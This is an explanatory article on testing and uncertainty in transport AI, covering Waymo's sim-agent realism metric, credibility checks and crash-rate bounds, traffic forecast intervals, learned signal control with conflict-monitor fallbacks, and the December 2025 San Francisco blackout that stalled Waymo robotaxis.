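The realism score compares these 32 futures with the one that happened. For each road user, the scoring program computes nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, and whether it collided or left the road. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the 2025 version also checks whether vehicles ran a red light. The program sorts the simulated values of each feature into a histogram and finds the share of them that fall in the same bin as the recorded value. It averages the logarithms of these shares over time,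 then combines the results for the features using fixed weights.

Suppose a recorded car drives at 10 m/s for four seconds and then at 5 m/s for four. Thirty-two perfect copies put half of their speed values in each of two histogram bins, so they score 0.5 for speed at every step. A simulated car that drove at 5 m/s first and 10 m/s afterwards would score the same, because the histogram ignores timing. Even an exact copy of the recordings therefore scored only 0.722 in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical maximum for that version.

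Agents that held their speed and heading scored 0.287 in 2023, and the winner, MVTE, scored 0.645. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports 0.517 for the same model because it predates Waymo's revision of the scoring code. Scores from different versions of the code are not comparable.

Waymo is holding no formal challenge in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page. A third-party tracker, Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, ranks SMART-R1, a version of SMART with added reinforcement learning, first with a score of 0.7858. The next two entries score 0.7852 and 0.7851, and all 14 entries score between 0.769 and 0.786. The top score in Wizwand's other listing, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, is 0.7865.

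### What a high average hides

A model could score zero in 30 dangerous scenes out of 45,000 and its average score would drop by only about 0.0005, less than the gap between first and second place. The recordings also contain few close calls. Montali and colleagues left out road users who appear after the start of a scene, so the test can't include a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

The score is also insensitive to how severe failures are. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse points out that collisions and road departures each make up 25% of the score, but each counts only once per simulated future. When Cornelisse took perfect copies of the recordings and added one collision to each of the 32 futures, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single future instead barely changed the score.

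Errors in the recordings distort the score further. In a sample of 5,000 training scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and Cornelisse considers nearly all of the collisions labelling errors. A policy that copied the human paths but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would put it about 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, though the leaderboard uses other scenes. A developer who tunes agents for the last few thousandths of the score may partly be teaching them the labelling errors.

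*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar mismatch between realism and safety. A small SMART model with closed-loop training scored 0.755 on realism, compared with 0.725 for agents trained mainly by driving among copies of themselves. Yet the SMART agents collided more and completed fewer trips. These results don't settle which agents are better for testing, since real drivers crash and a simulator without bad drivers would be too easy.

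### Generative world models

Models like SMART simulate road users as boxes moving on a map, whereas a generative world model produces the data that the car's sensors would record. Waymo (2026) announced a world model of this kind in February. It is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes, and produces both camera images and lidar data.

Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout, the signals and the other road users, or describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Because Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied set of videos, it can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. An engineer could presumably also request a scene in which an officer waves traffic through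 a red light.

Such scenes can expose a planner's mistakes, but they are weak evidence of its crash rate, because generating a thousand scenes with elephants doesn't show how often a car will meet one. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated sensor data or road users match reality, and there would be little real data to compare many of its examples with.

The same problem affects replaying a real drive with a different decision, a use that Waymo highlights. An engineer can ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the generated driver in the other lane reacts, so it may be wrong even if the images stay convincing. Waymo also acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and it has built a more efficient variant for them.

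### Recognising agents that are not credible

A simulator could monitor its own agents and mark a run as not credible when a score exceeds a threshold. One possible score is how improbable the tested car's moves are under the agents' model. Suppose the model usually gives the car's next move a probability of about 0.2, but a new planner repeatedly makes moves with a probability of 0.002. The agents are then reacting to a driver unlike those in the recordings. A running sum such as CUSUM could accumulate this evidence over the run. Scoring the agents' own moves would be of little use, because the simulator draws them from the same model and most will therefore be probable.

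A second possible uncertainty score is the spread between the outputs of several agent models. Computing time matters less in a simulator than in a car, because tests can run overnight. But the models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes, and ensembles barely detected new cities in the Shifts tests. Uncertainty did predict failures in the self-play experiments of Marvi and colleagues.

The simplest score is the distance between the tested car's path and the recorded one. Zhang and colleagues used it to help select their scenes, but it is a crude guide to credibility because a car that stops ten metres early on an empty street deviates more than one that cuts half a metre into a cyclist's path.

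Simulators can also check for impossible motion. In *ReactSim-Bench*, CATK's agents broke the limits on acceleration at a rate of 10.3%, compared with 0.2% for recorded vehicles. Checks for overlapping vehicles or for leaving the road are poor at distinguishing simulated driving from real driving. Recorded vehicles overlapped one another at a rate of 2.25%, and CATK's agents at 2.22%. A simulator that rejected every path that left the road would reject about one in six of the real paths in Cornelisse's sample.

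These results are averages over whole benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether likelihood, spread or distance would have identified the individual runs in which their agents failed.

### Why calibration is hardest here

An engineer can set a monitor's alarm threshold by computing its uncertainty score on recorded scenes in which the car follows its original path, then estimating the false alarm rate. That threshold is valid for cars that drive like the recorded one, but it may be badly wrong for a planner that drives differently, which is when the monitor matters most.

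Estimating the miss rate requires examples of simulated agents behaving in ways real drivers would not. Each recording shows only one future, so if the tested car departs from it, nobody knows how the people around the car would have reacted. Engineers cannot collect those reactions, whereas they can at least reset the threshold of an image-based monitor using normal drives on real roads.

Every score can also miss an error when the planner and the simulated agents learn from the same data. Suppose that in the recordings of one junction, oncoming drivers always let a left-turning car go first, perhaps because it was a conspicuous test vehicle. The planner learns to turn in front of oncoming agents that have learned to yield. In simulation, the turn goes smoothly, the moves are likely, the models agree and the path is close to the recording. On the road, the first oncoming driver who doesn't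 yield may hit the car.

Training the agents on recordings from other companies or cities would reduce this risk, except for events missing from all of the recordings. Even the unusual paths in *ReactSim-Bench* came from a learned planner, so they may not include the strangest paths another planner would take.

### What to do with a run that is not credible

The tester can repeat the run with rule-based agents, which are predictable and need little computing power but are less realistic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, under the 2024 version of Waymo's scoring. According to Cornelisse, even 0.72 was in the middle or lower part of that year's leaderboard. Replaying recorded traffic is the other easy substitute, but in *ReactSim-Bench* it caused about one at-fault collision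 per scene.

Replacing the learned agents with recorded drivers, who never yield, or rule-based drivers, who nearly always do, can help check a simulated result. If the tested car avoids a crash even among the recorded drivers, or crashes even among the rule-based ones, the result depends less on the learned agents. This is not a strict test, because a real driver might swerve towards the car in a way that neither substitute includes.

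A track test replaces the simulated car with a real one. The EU's test scenarios, for example, include a car, motorcycle or bicycle that cuts in at different speeds and distances. Such tests are slow. The other vehicles also usually follow a script, so the tests show how the tested car responds but not how ordinary drivers would respond to it.

Excluding the run is the option that takes the least work and the easiest to misuse. Unusual behaviour by the tested car can cause a crash and also make the agents unreliable, so the excluded runs may contain many of the planner's worst mistakes. Montali and colleagues warn of a related problem with an entry called CAD, which discarded simulated futures that ended in a collision. Some of those collisions could have been the tested car's fault, so discarding them would make its planner look safer than it is.

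### Bounds on the crash rate

Suppose a planner completes 10,000 runs and crashes in three, a rate of 0.03%. A credibility check then rejects 200 of the other 9,997 runs. If the planner would have crashed in none of these with realistic traffic, the rate remains 0.03%. If it would have crashed in all of them, there are 203 crashes and the rate is 2.03%. In general, with c crashes in credible runs and u runs that are not credible, out of n in total,

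c/n ≤ crash rate ≤ (c + u)/n

(If the 200 runs were additional to the 10,000, the upper bound would be 203/10,200, or 1.99%.)

A tester who drops the 200 runs gets a crash rate of 3/9,800, or 0.031%. This assumes that the planner crashes as often in the dropped runs as in the rest. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Crash rate in the 200 runs | Crash rate over all 10,000 |
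|---|---|
| Zero | 0.030% |
| Same as in the credible runs | 0.031% |
| 10 times as high | 0.036% |
| 100 times as high | 0.091% |
| 100% | 2.030% |

Chance also matters when there are only three crashes. Even if every run were credible, a 95% confidence interval for the crash rate would extend from about 0.006% to 0.09%. More runs would narrow that interval, but not the bounds that allow for runs that are not credible. If 2% of runs are not credible, those bounds are two percentage points apart even with a million runs.

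Testing some of the excluded scenarios in another way narrows the bounds on the crash rate. Suppose engineers pick 20 of the 200 at random, reproduce them on a track and see no crashes. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 28 of the 200 would have ended in a crash, which lowers the upper bound from 2.03% to 0.31%. This assumes that the drivers on the track behave realistically.

The lower bound is also unreliable, because the true rate could be zero if agents with unrealistic behaviour caused the three crashes. Any unrealistic run that the credibility check misses can leave the true rate outside the bounds.

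### What regulators ask for

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have a part on the credibility of simulators. In the original 2022 text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer has to:

- define the range of uses for which the simulator is valid;
- compare its results with real data, covering as much of the relevant ODD as possible;
- search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour;
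- estimate the uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the structure of the models, work out its effect on the results, and add safety margins where needed;
- try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty;
- measure how much the results of random models vary, and be able to repeat any run exactly;
- record all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which may also carry out physical tests.

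The rules mention interaction between road users as something to validate, so they cover simulated agents. They set no minimum accuracy, so the manufacturer must define and justify a threshold. They also require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios. This is very hard to prove for learned agents, because they hit the test car much more often in *ReactSim-Bench* when the car left its recorded path.

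The text suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate the uncertainty due to a model's structure. A manufacturer could therefore repeat its tests with several kinds of agent and report how much the crash rate changes. The credibility rules do not specify how to count excluded runs.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The text for vehicle approvals is UN Regulation No. 185, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that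 relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

The forum prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to adopt through its own process (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London's summary of the draft for the simulator vendor rFpro, says manufacturers would have to document a simulator's scope, assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk and sets no fixed level of fidelity.

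Authorities may also use simulation for their own checks. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the scope and capability of the simulator. If an authority runs these tests with the manufacturer's own agents, it may only reproduce the agents' errors. GlobalAutoRegs also records that credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins were among the outstanding issues at a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones.

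## City traffic forecasts and signal control

Researchers also train models to forecast traffic on whole road networks and to control traffic lights. A bad forecast at this scale can cause a queue that grows until it blocks the next junction, but it seldom causes a crash directly.

### What an interval offers an operator

Road-network forecasts often use loop detectors, wires in the road surface that register passing vehicles. A graph neural network forecasts the readings of all the detectors together. It links nearby detectors, more strongly if the road between them is short, and combines each detector's recent readings with those of its neighbors. A jam at one detector can therefore lower the forecast speed on the road behind it.

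A prediction interval adds a range to each forecast. Suppose a model forecasts that traffic on a highway will be moving at 45 mph in an hour. If the 95% interval runs from 40 to 50 mph, the operator doesn't need to intervene. If it runs from 15 to 60 mph, a jam is possible and the operator may want to prepare a diversion. *Measuring the Confidence of Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) also suggests using intervals to plan signal timings and decide where to add sensors.

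That study used a year of data from ten detectors in Madrid. At one busy detector, the 90% interval widened from 528 vehicles an hour for a forecast 15 minutes ahead to 1,221 for a forecast two hours ahead. At a quiet detector, it widened only from 70 to 95.

### Six methods on Los Angeles highways

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting*, made the first systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for deep networks that forecast across space and time. Their traffic data, METR-LA, contain four months of speeds from 207 detectors on Los Angeles County highways. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus 40 for every mph the true speed fell outside it, so lower scores are better. An interval from 50 to 60 mph scores 10 if the true speed is 55, and 10 + 2 × 40 = 90 if it is 48.

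The table gives the results for forecasts one hour ahead.

| Method | Source of the interval | Mean error (mph) | Width (mph) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 25 networks, each trained on a random half of the data | 3.99 | 11.65 | 38.58 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 runs of one network with random units off | 3.70 | 14.46 | 43.11 |
| Posterior sampling | 25 networks with different plausible weights | 3.00 | 18.79 | 30.35 |
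| Quantile regression | One network trained to output the ends of the interval | 3.19 | 14.50 | 25.74 |
| Spline quantile regression | One network trained to output a whole distribution | 3.75 | 8.38 | 60.56 |
| Interval-score regression | One network trained on the interval score itself | 3.65 | 15.55 | 24.33 |

Monte Carlo dropout and quantile regression produced intervals of almost the same average width, but dropout scored far worse because its intervals were wide in the wrong places. The true speed fell outside the interval by an average of 0.72 mph for dropout and 0.28 mph for quantile regression, counting speeds inside the interval as zero. These averages are the score minus the average width, divided by 40.

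This is probably because dropout measures only epistemic uncertainty, while much of the error in a traffic forecast comes from day-to-day variation in drivers' choices. Direct tests of coverage are consistent with this. *CONTINA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied taxi and shared-bike demand in New York and Chicago and found that dropout's 90% intervals contained the true value only 32% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

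Calibrating on past errors largely solves this problem while traffic patterns stay the same. In the Madrid tests, conformal intervals covered 88% to 92% of the true values at every detector and for every forecast time, against a target of 90%. Intervals from the spread among a random forest's decision trees covered 83% to 87%. Intervals from evidential deep learning, in which one network estimates both kinds of uncertainty, covered 18% to 100%. However, the test weeks came from the same months as the training and calibration weeks, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a year when traffic changes.

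### Narrower conformal intervals

Standard conformal prediction treats past errors as exchangeable, but a jam or a storm affects many detectors at once. *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits forecast errors into a smooth part that neighbouring detectors share and a local part that varies between detectors. Its method, SCALE, uses the shared part to estimate the state of the network and adjusts each detector's prediction interval for its local fluctuations. The guarantee holds only if the local parts are exchangeable given the shared parts.

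SCALE was compared with earlier conformal methods on METR-LA and on three sets of Californian traffic counts, including PEMS08. The results below are for 95% intervals one step ahead, with widths in mph for METR-LA and in vehicles per five minutes for PEMS08.

| Method | METR-LA coverage | METR-LA width | PEMS08 coverage | PEMS08 width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 94.7% | 13.6 | 94.9% | 72.6 |
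| Most recent errors only | 91.0% | 12.0 | 92.0% | 66.2 |
| CoREL, which learns links between detectors | 95.1% | 12.2 | 95.0% | 64.6 |
| SCALE | 94.4% | 11.7 | 95.5% | 61.2 |

On PEMS08, SCALE was better than CoREL on both measures. On METR-LA, SCALE's intervals were narrower but covered slightly less, and on PEMS04, CoREL had the better interval score. SCALE's advantage over standard conformal prediction is clearer, with intervals 14% to 16% narrower in the table.

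Some methods also produce intervals for locations without a detector. *OmniST* (2026) reports 92.1% coverage at such locations in a network of 325 detectors in California, and at least 92.0% when 30% or 50% of the detectors dropped out.

### Coverage when demand changes

Even gradual change can make a fixed calibration unreliable. *OmniST* calibrated prediction intervals on the first half of a year of data from Delhi and tested them on the second half. Coverage was 76% overall and only 50% in the final third of the year, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating on a moving window of recent errors and adapting the miss rate raised coverage in the final third to 96%, but widened the intervals.

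Yang and colleagues adapt the miss rate separately for each part of a city, because a new railway station may change demand in only one district. They calibrated on December data and made hourly forecasts from January to April. For shared bikes in Chicago, coverage from standard conformal prediction in the worst district fell from 86.2% in January to 71.0% in April. Their method kept it between 89.0% and 89.4% in all four months.

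This correction can take hours after a sudden change in traffic. At the published settings, if a district's 90% intervals had been performing normally, they would have to miss every observed value for about six hours before the working miss rate fell below zero and the method switched to its widest interval. If a bridge closed at the start of the morning peak, the peak could be over before that switch.

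The lockdown of March 2020 was a much larger break. *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks* (2023) trained models on demand for Chicago's rail stations and ride-hailing services up to mid-February 2020, then tested them before, during and after the stay-at-home order. One of the models predicted a bell curve for each place and quarter of an hour. Its 95% intervals gave these results:

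| Test period in 2020 | Rail coverage | Rail calibration error | Ride-hailing coverage | Ride-hailing calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–15 March | 96.5% | 0.049 | 93.3% | 0.019 |
| 16–29 March (stay-at-home) | 96.0% | 0.258 | 88.1% | 0.291 |
| 22 June–5 July | 94.9% | 0.214 | 90.2% | 0.171 |
| October | 93.7% | 0.017 | 89.1% | 0.128 |

Rail coverage barely moved during the lockdown, although the forecasts had become nearly useless. Their average error rose from 19% of ridership to 105%.

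The intervals still contained the true values because they were very wide relative to the remaining traffic. Their average width shrank from 39 passengers to 16, but average ridership fell from about 41 to fewer than five. An interval from 0 to 16 covers almost any count at a nearly empty station.

Calibration error revealed the problem because it compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcomes. For example, half of the true values should fall below the predicted median. If a model trained on normal demand mostly forecast too many passengers during the lockdown, far more than half would have fallen below it. The rail model's calibration error rose fivefold, so the study overstates its result when it concludes that the uncertainty predictions stayed accurate through the disruption. An operator who monitored only the coverage of the 95% intervals would have had no warning of the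 problem.

Road forecasts also lose accuracy over the years, though they may behave differently from rail and ride-hailing forecasts. *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) trained models on road speeds from spring 2019 and tested them on data from 2020 to 2022. Even the methods designed for unfamiliar conditions became considerably less accurate. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024), most leading models did worse than a simple neural network on data from later years.

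### Traffic lights that learn

Conventional signals follow one of two kinds of plan. A fixed-time plan gives each direction a set amount of green whatever the traffic, while a vehicle-actuated plan uses detectors and simple rules to extend or end a green. Reinforcement learning replaces these rules with a controller that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the usual set-up:

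1. The controller receives the state of the junction, such as the length of each queue.
2. It chooses a phase, which is a group of movements that can have a green light together.
3. It receives a reward, for example minus the number of waiting vehicles.
4. Training adjusts a neural network to predict the total future reward of each phase, with later rewards counting for less. The controller then picks the phase with the highest prediction.

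The network outputs a number for every phase even when a queue is longer than any in training, as when a stadium empties 80 cars into one street and no training queue exceeded 30. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, give an idea of how much unusual demand can matter. They trained controllers for a simulated grid of nine junctions in central Athens, then trained them further on the mixtures of demand that the controllers handled worst. This shortened queues in all eight test scenarios, by up to 51%, and also on a road network not used in training.

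Failed detectors are a separate and common problem. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control on real streets, describes loop detectors as highly vulnerable to wear. A detector that misses half of the cars makes the queue look short. Short queues are common in the training data, so an unfamiliarity score may stay low while the real queue grows. Comparing the detector's readings with those of its neighbours, or with the forecast interval for that detector, would be a better check.

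Several methods make controllers less dependent on any one detector. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates the traffic at junctions that have no sensors, and its controllers did better than conventional ones at various rates of missing data. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) combines detector readings with data from connected vehicles. The combined controller was much less sensitive to missed vehicles than one using only detector queues. The share of vehicles missed on a faulty lane mattered more than the number of faulty lanes.

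Erring on the side of caution can even help. *The Real Deal* cites a finding that moderately overestimating queue lengths improved adaptive control.

### Handing a junction back to a conventional plan

These methods make the learned controller more robust, whereas a fallback in the style of the Simplex architecture would return the junction to a conventional plan. Switching plans is simple, but deciding when a computer should do it is difficult. According to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), signal controllers typically store several plans already, and in some areas staff in a traffic management centre can change the plan after an accident.

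*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a learned controller with conformal prediction intervals, calibrated separately for groups of sensors with similar past errors. A city could change signal plans when too many sensors have readings outside their intervals.

With 207 detectors and 95% intervals, about ten readings would fall outside their intervals at any moment in normal traffic. If the errors were independent and forecasts came every five minutes, the count would exceed 20 only about once every two days. But real errors are correlated across the network, so an ordinary rainstorm could push the count far above 20, even though the learned controller might handle the rain well.

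The right fallback plan also depends on what went wrong. An actuated plan suits unusual demand as long as the detectors work. If they have failed, it receives the same bad inputs as the learned controller, and a fixed-time plan is the better choice. But a fixed-time plan designed for a normal evening could make the queue outside the stadium worse.

To know whether switching to the backup plan helps, engineers would have to compare that plan with the learned controller under the unusual conditions that trigger the switch. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often compare learned control mainly with fixed-time plans, although actuated control is the prevailing practice. A learned controller that beats a fixed-time plan may still perform worse than the actuated control it replaced.

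### The conflict monitor

Conventional signals already have a fallback for a much more dangerous fault, in which two crossing streams of traffic both get a green light. A separate device, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit, checks the signals. If it detects such a conflict, it overrides the controller and makes the lights flash. The US federal signal manual, in Roundabout Tech's *part 4g flashing operation of traffic control signals*, requires a monitor circuit that can start the flashing and an independent mechanism to produce it.

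The Texas transport department's *Section 4* specifies that signals in all directions should flash red after a malfunction. The Florida transport department's *chapter 3 signals* allows the monitor to start the flashing at any time, even during a green light. The signals then keep flashing until a technician fixes the problem, according to *Knowledge Base*, a public information page from Jefferson County, Colorado.

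This fallback is easy to specify because engineers can list the forbidden states in advance. A junction with eight signal groups has 28 pairs, and an engineer can mark each pair as compatible or conflicting. There are only 256 combinations of green and not green, so a technician could test them all. The monitor doesn't need a forecast, training data or an estimate of how often conflicts occur. It would work the same way behind a learned controller.

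Engineers can list which green signals conflict, because those combinations are wrong at any hour and in any city, but they have no such list for unfamiliar traffic. One hour of five-minute readings from 207 detectors contains 2,484 numbers, and most unusual combinations of them are harmless. A queue of 80 cars may be normal after a football match but a sign of a blocked road on a Tuesday morning. An engineer therefore has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm and accept some false alarms and some misses.

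The conflict monitor also detects only a narrow range of faults. It would not intervene if a learned controller kept a side street on red for 20 minutes. Jefferson County notes that strong winds or crashes sometimes turn signal heads towards the wrong traffic, so drivers can see conflicting greens even when the electrical outputs are correct.

Flashing red is also a crude response. It immediately removes the conflicting greens, but a busy junction then handles far fewer vehicles, and safety depends on every driver and any driverless cars treating the junction as an all-way stop.

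## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

When a power cut leaves a traffic signal dark, drivers in California must treat the junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo's driverless taxis do the same. If a car is unsure, it asks remote assistance to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer. This is a sensible fallback for a single car, because the answer usually comes quickly. But on 20 December 2025, an outage linked to a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, leaving hundreds of Waymo's cars driving among dark signals. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions across the city.

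### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo (2026) described the day in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in driverless cars. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) adds details from the records of the city's emergency services. Together they give this timeline, in which Waymo's times are approximate:

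| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo delays by 40 minutes. |
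| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking a street near another fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day. |

Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals went dark. Traffic had worsened and the sun had just set, and either could have made the cars less certain. According to *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, texted Mayor Daniel Lurie at 8:24 pm that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

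### What the stoppage figures count

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a conference with regulators on 9 January. Three weeks later, it disclosed some figures in its filing. 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

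This figure counts stops, with an average of 1.9 per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreports it as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, some of which had parked out of the way of traffic. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases. The city's records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

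A car that eventually drove on may still have blocked a junction for a long time. If every stop had lasted two minutes, the cars would have been stopped for a total of 53 hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

Waymo points out that not all of the 1,593 stops were failures at dark signals. Some cars stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary situations such as a crowded merge. But a car stuck behind another stalled Waymo was also stuck because of the blackout, and the company does not say how many stops occur on a normal Saturday.

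Three days after the outage, Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, more than four for every recorded stop. However, that count would presumably include a car that waited ten minutes for an answer before crossing.

### Blocked emergency vehicles and buses

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymos blocked Muni transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. The city also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage itself.

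Evidence at the March hearing included video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A deputy fire chief said that one car had driven into an area the city had told companies to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, testified that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

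While more robotaxis were blocking streets, the outage also made each blocked street more harmful because more emergency vehicles needed to get through. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than average, partly because people were trapped in lifts and the power cut had set off building alarms.

### A queue for remote assistance

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received that day or how long each one took, but invented figures can show how quickly a backlog grows. Suppose 20 remote assistants take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that asks for help then waits 600/40 = 15 minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog.

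The same 20 people would cope easily on an ordinary day. Suppose each of 1,000 cars independently has a 3% chance of requesting help in any given minute, for an average of 30 requests a minute. The number exceeds 40 in about 3% of minutes, and the staff soon catch up. A minute with 60 or more requests occurs about once in three years.

In a blackout, one cause affects all the cars at once. If dark signals merely double each car's chance of asking, to 6%, then 60 requests a minute becomes the average, and it stays there until the power returns or the cars leave. For n cars that each ask with probability p, and a correlation ρ between the requests of any two cars,

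variance of the total = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If each of 1,000 cars has a 3% chance of making a request in a given minute, and the requests are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 5.4 requests a minute. A correlation of 0.01 between cars raises it to 17.9. An engineer who studied each car's requests separately would not see this correlation, and data from ordinary days might not contain it.

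Assuming that requests are independent causes a larger error as the fleet grows. Under that assumption, doubling the fleet raises the standard deviation of the number of requests by only 41%, so the company seems to need less spare capacity per car. In a blackout, however, the surge in requests doubles when the number of affected cars doubles.

The actual backlog may also have had other causes. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in the six hours before the suspension and each had needed confirmation, Waymo would have received about 20 requests a minute, which ten people could handle at 30 seconds each. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. Perhaps the requests peaked sharply, each took much longer than 30 seconds, or few staff were free.

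In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the way companies manage these queues adds to the delay. He says the industry often lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer. Pictures from the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff need to know which car in a row is holding up the rest, because clearing the ones behind it first achieves nothing. Smith also considers two other explanations, a loss of wireless communication and cars that rejected their assistants' advice, but Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

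### The rising cost of asking

The confirmation rule dates from Waymo's early deployment. Waymo says it adopted the rule out of caution and that the rule worked in smaller outages. Whether a car should request confirmation depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose a wrong decision to cross carries a penalty of 1,000, each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, and the assistant is always right. If the answer takes half a minute, the waiting penalty is 0.05, and a request is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.005%. If the answer takes 15 minutes, the penalty is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.15%.

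A car with a fixed threshold for requesting help makes requests just as readily when answers are slow as when they are prompt. Each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. In the hypothetical queue, a request takes up 1.5 seconds of the team's time, so one needless request ahead of 600 waiting cars adds 15 minutes to their combined wait.

In the Chronicle article, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without confirmation. That is plausible for many of the crossings, but Waymo has not published how often its staff told a car to wait, so nobody outside the company can judge how much safety the confirmations added.

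### When to suspend the service

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

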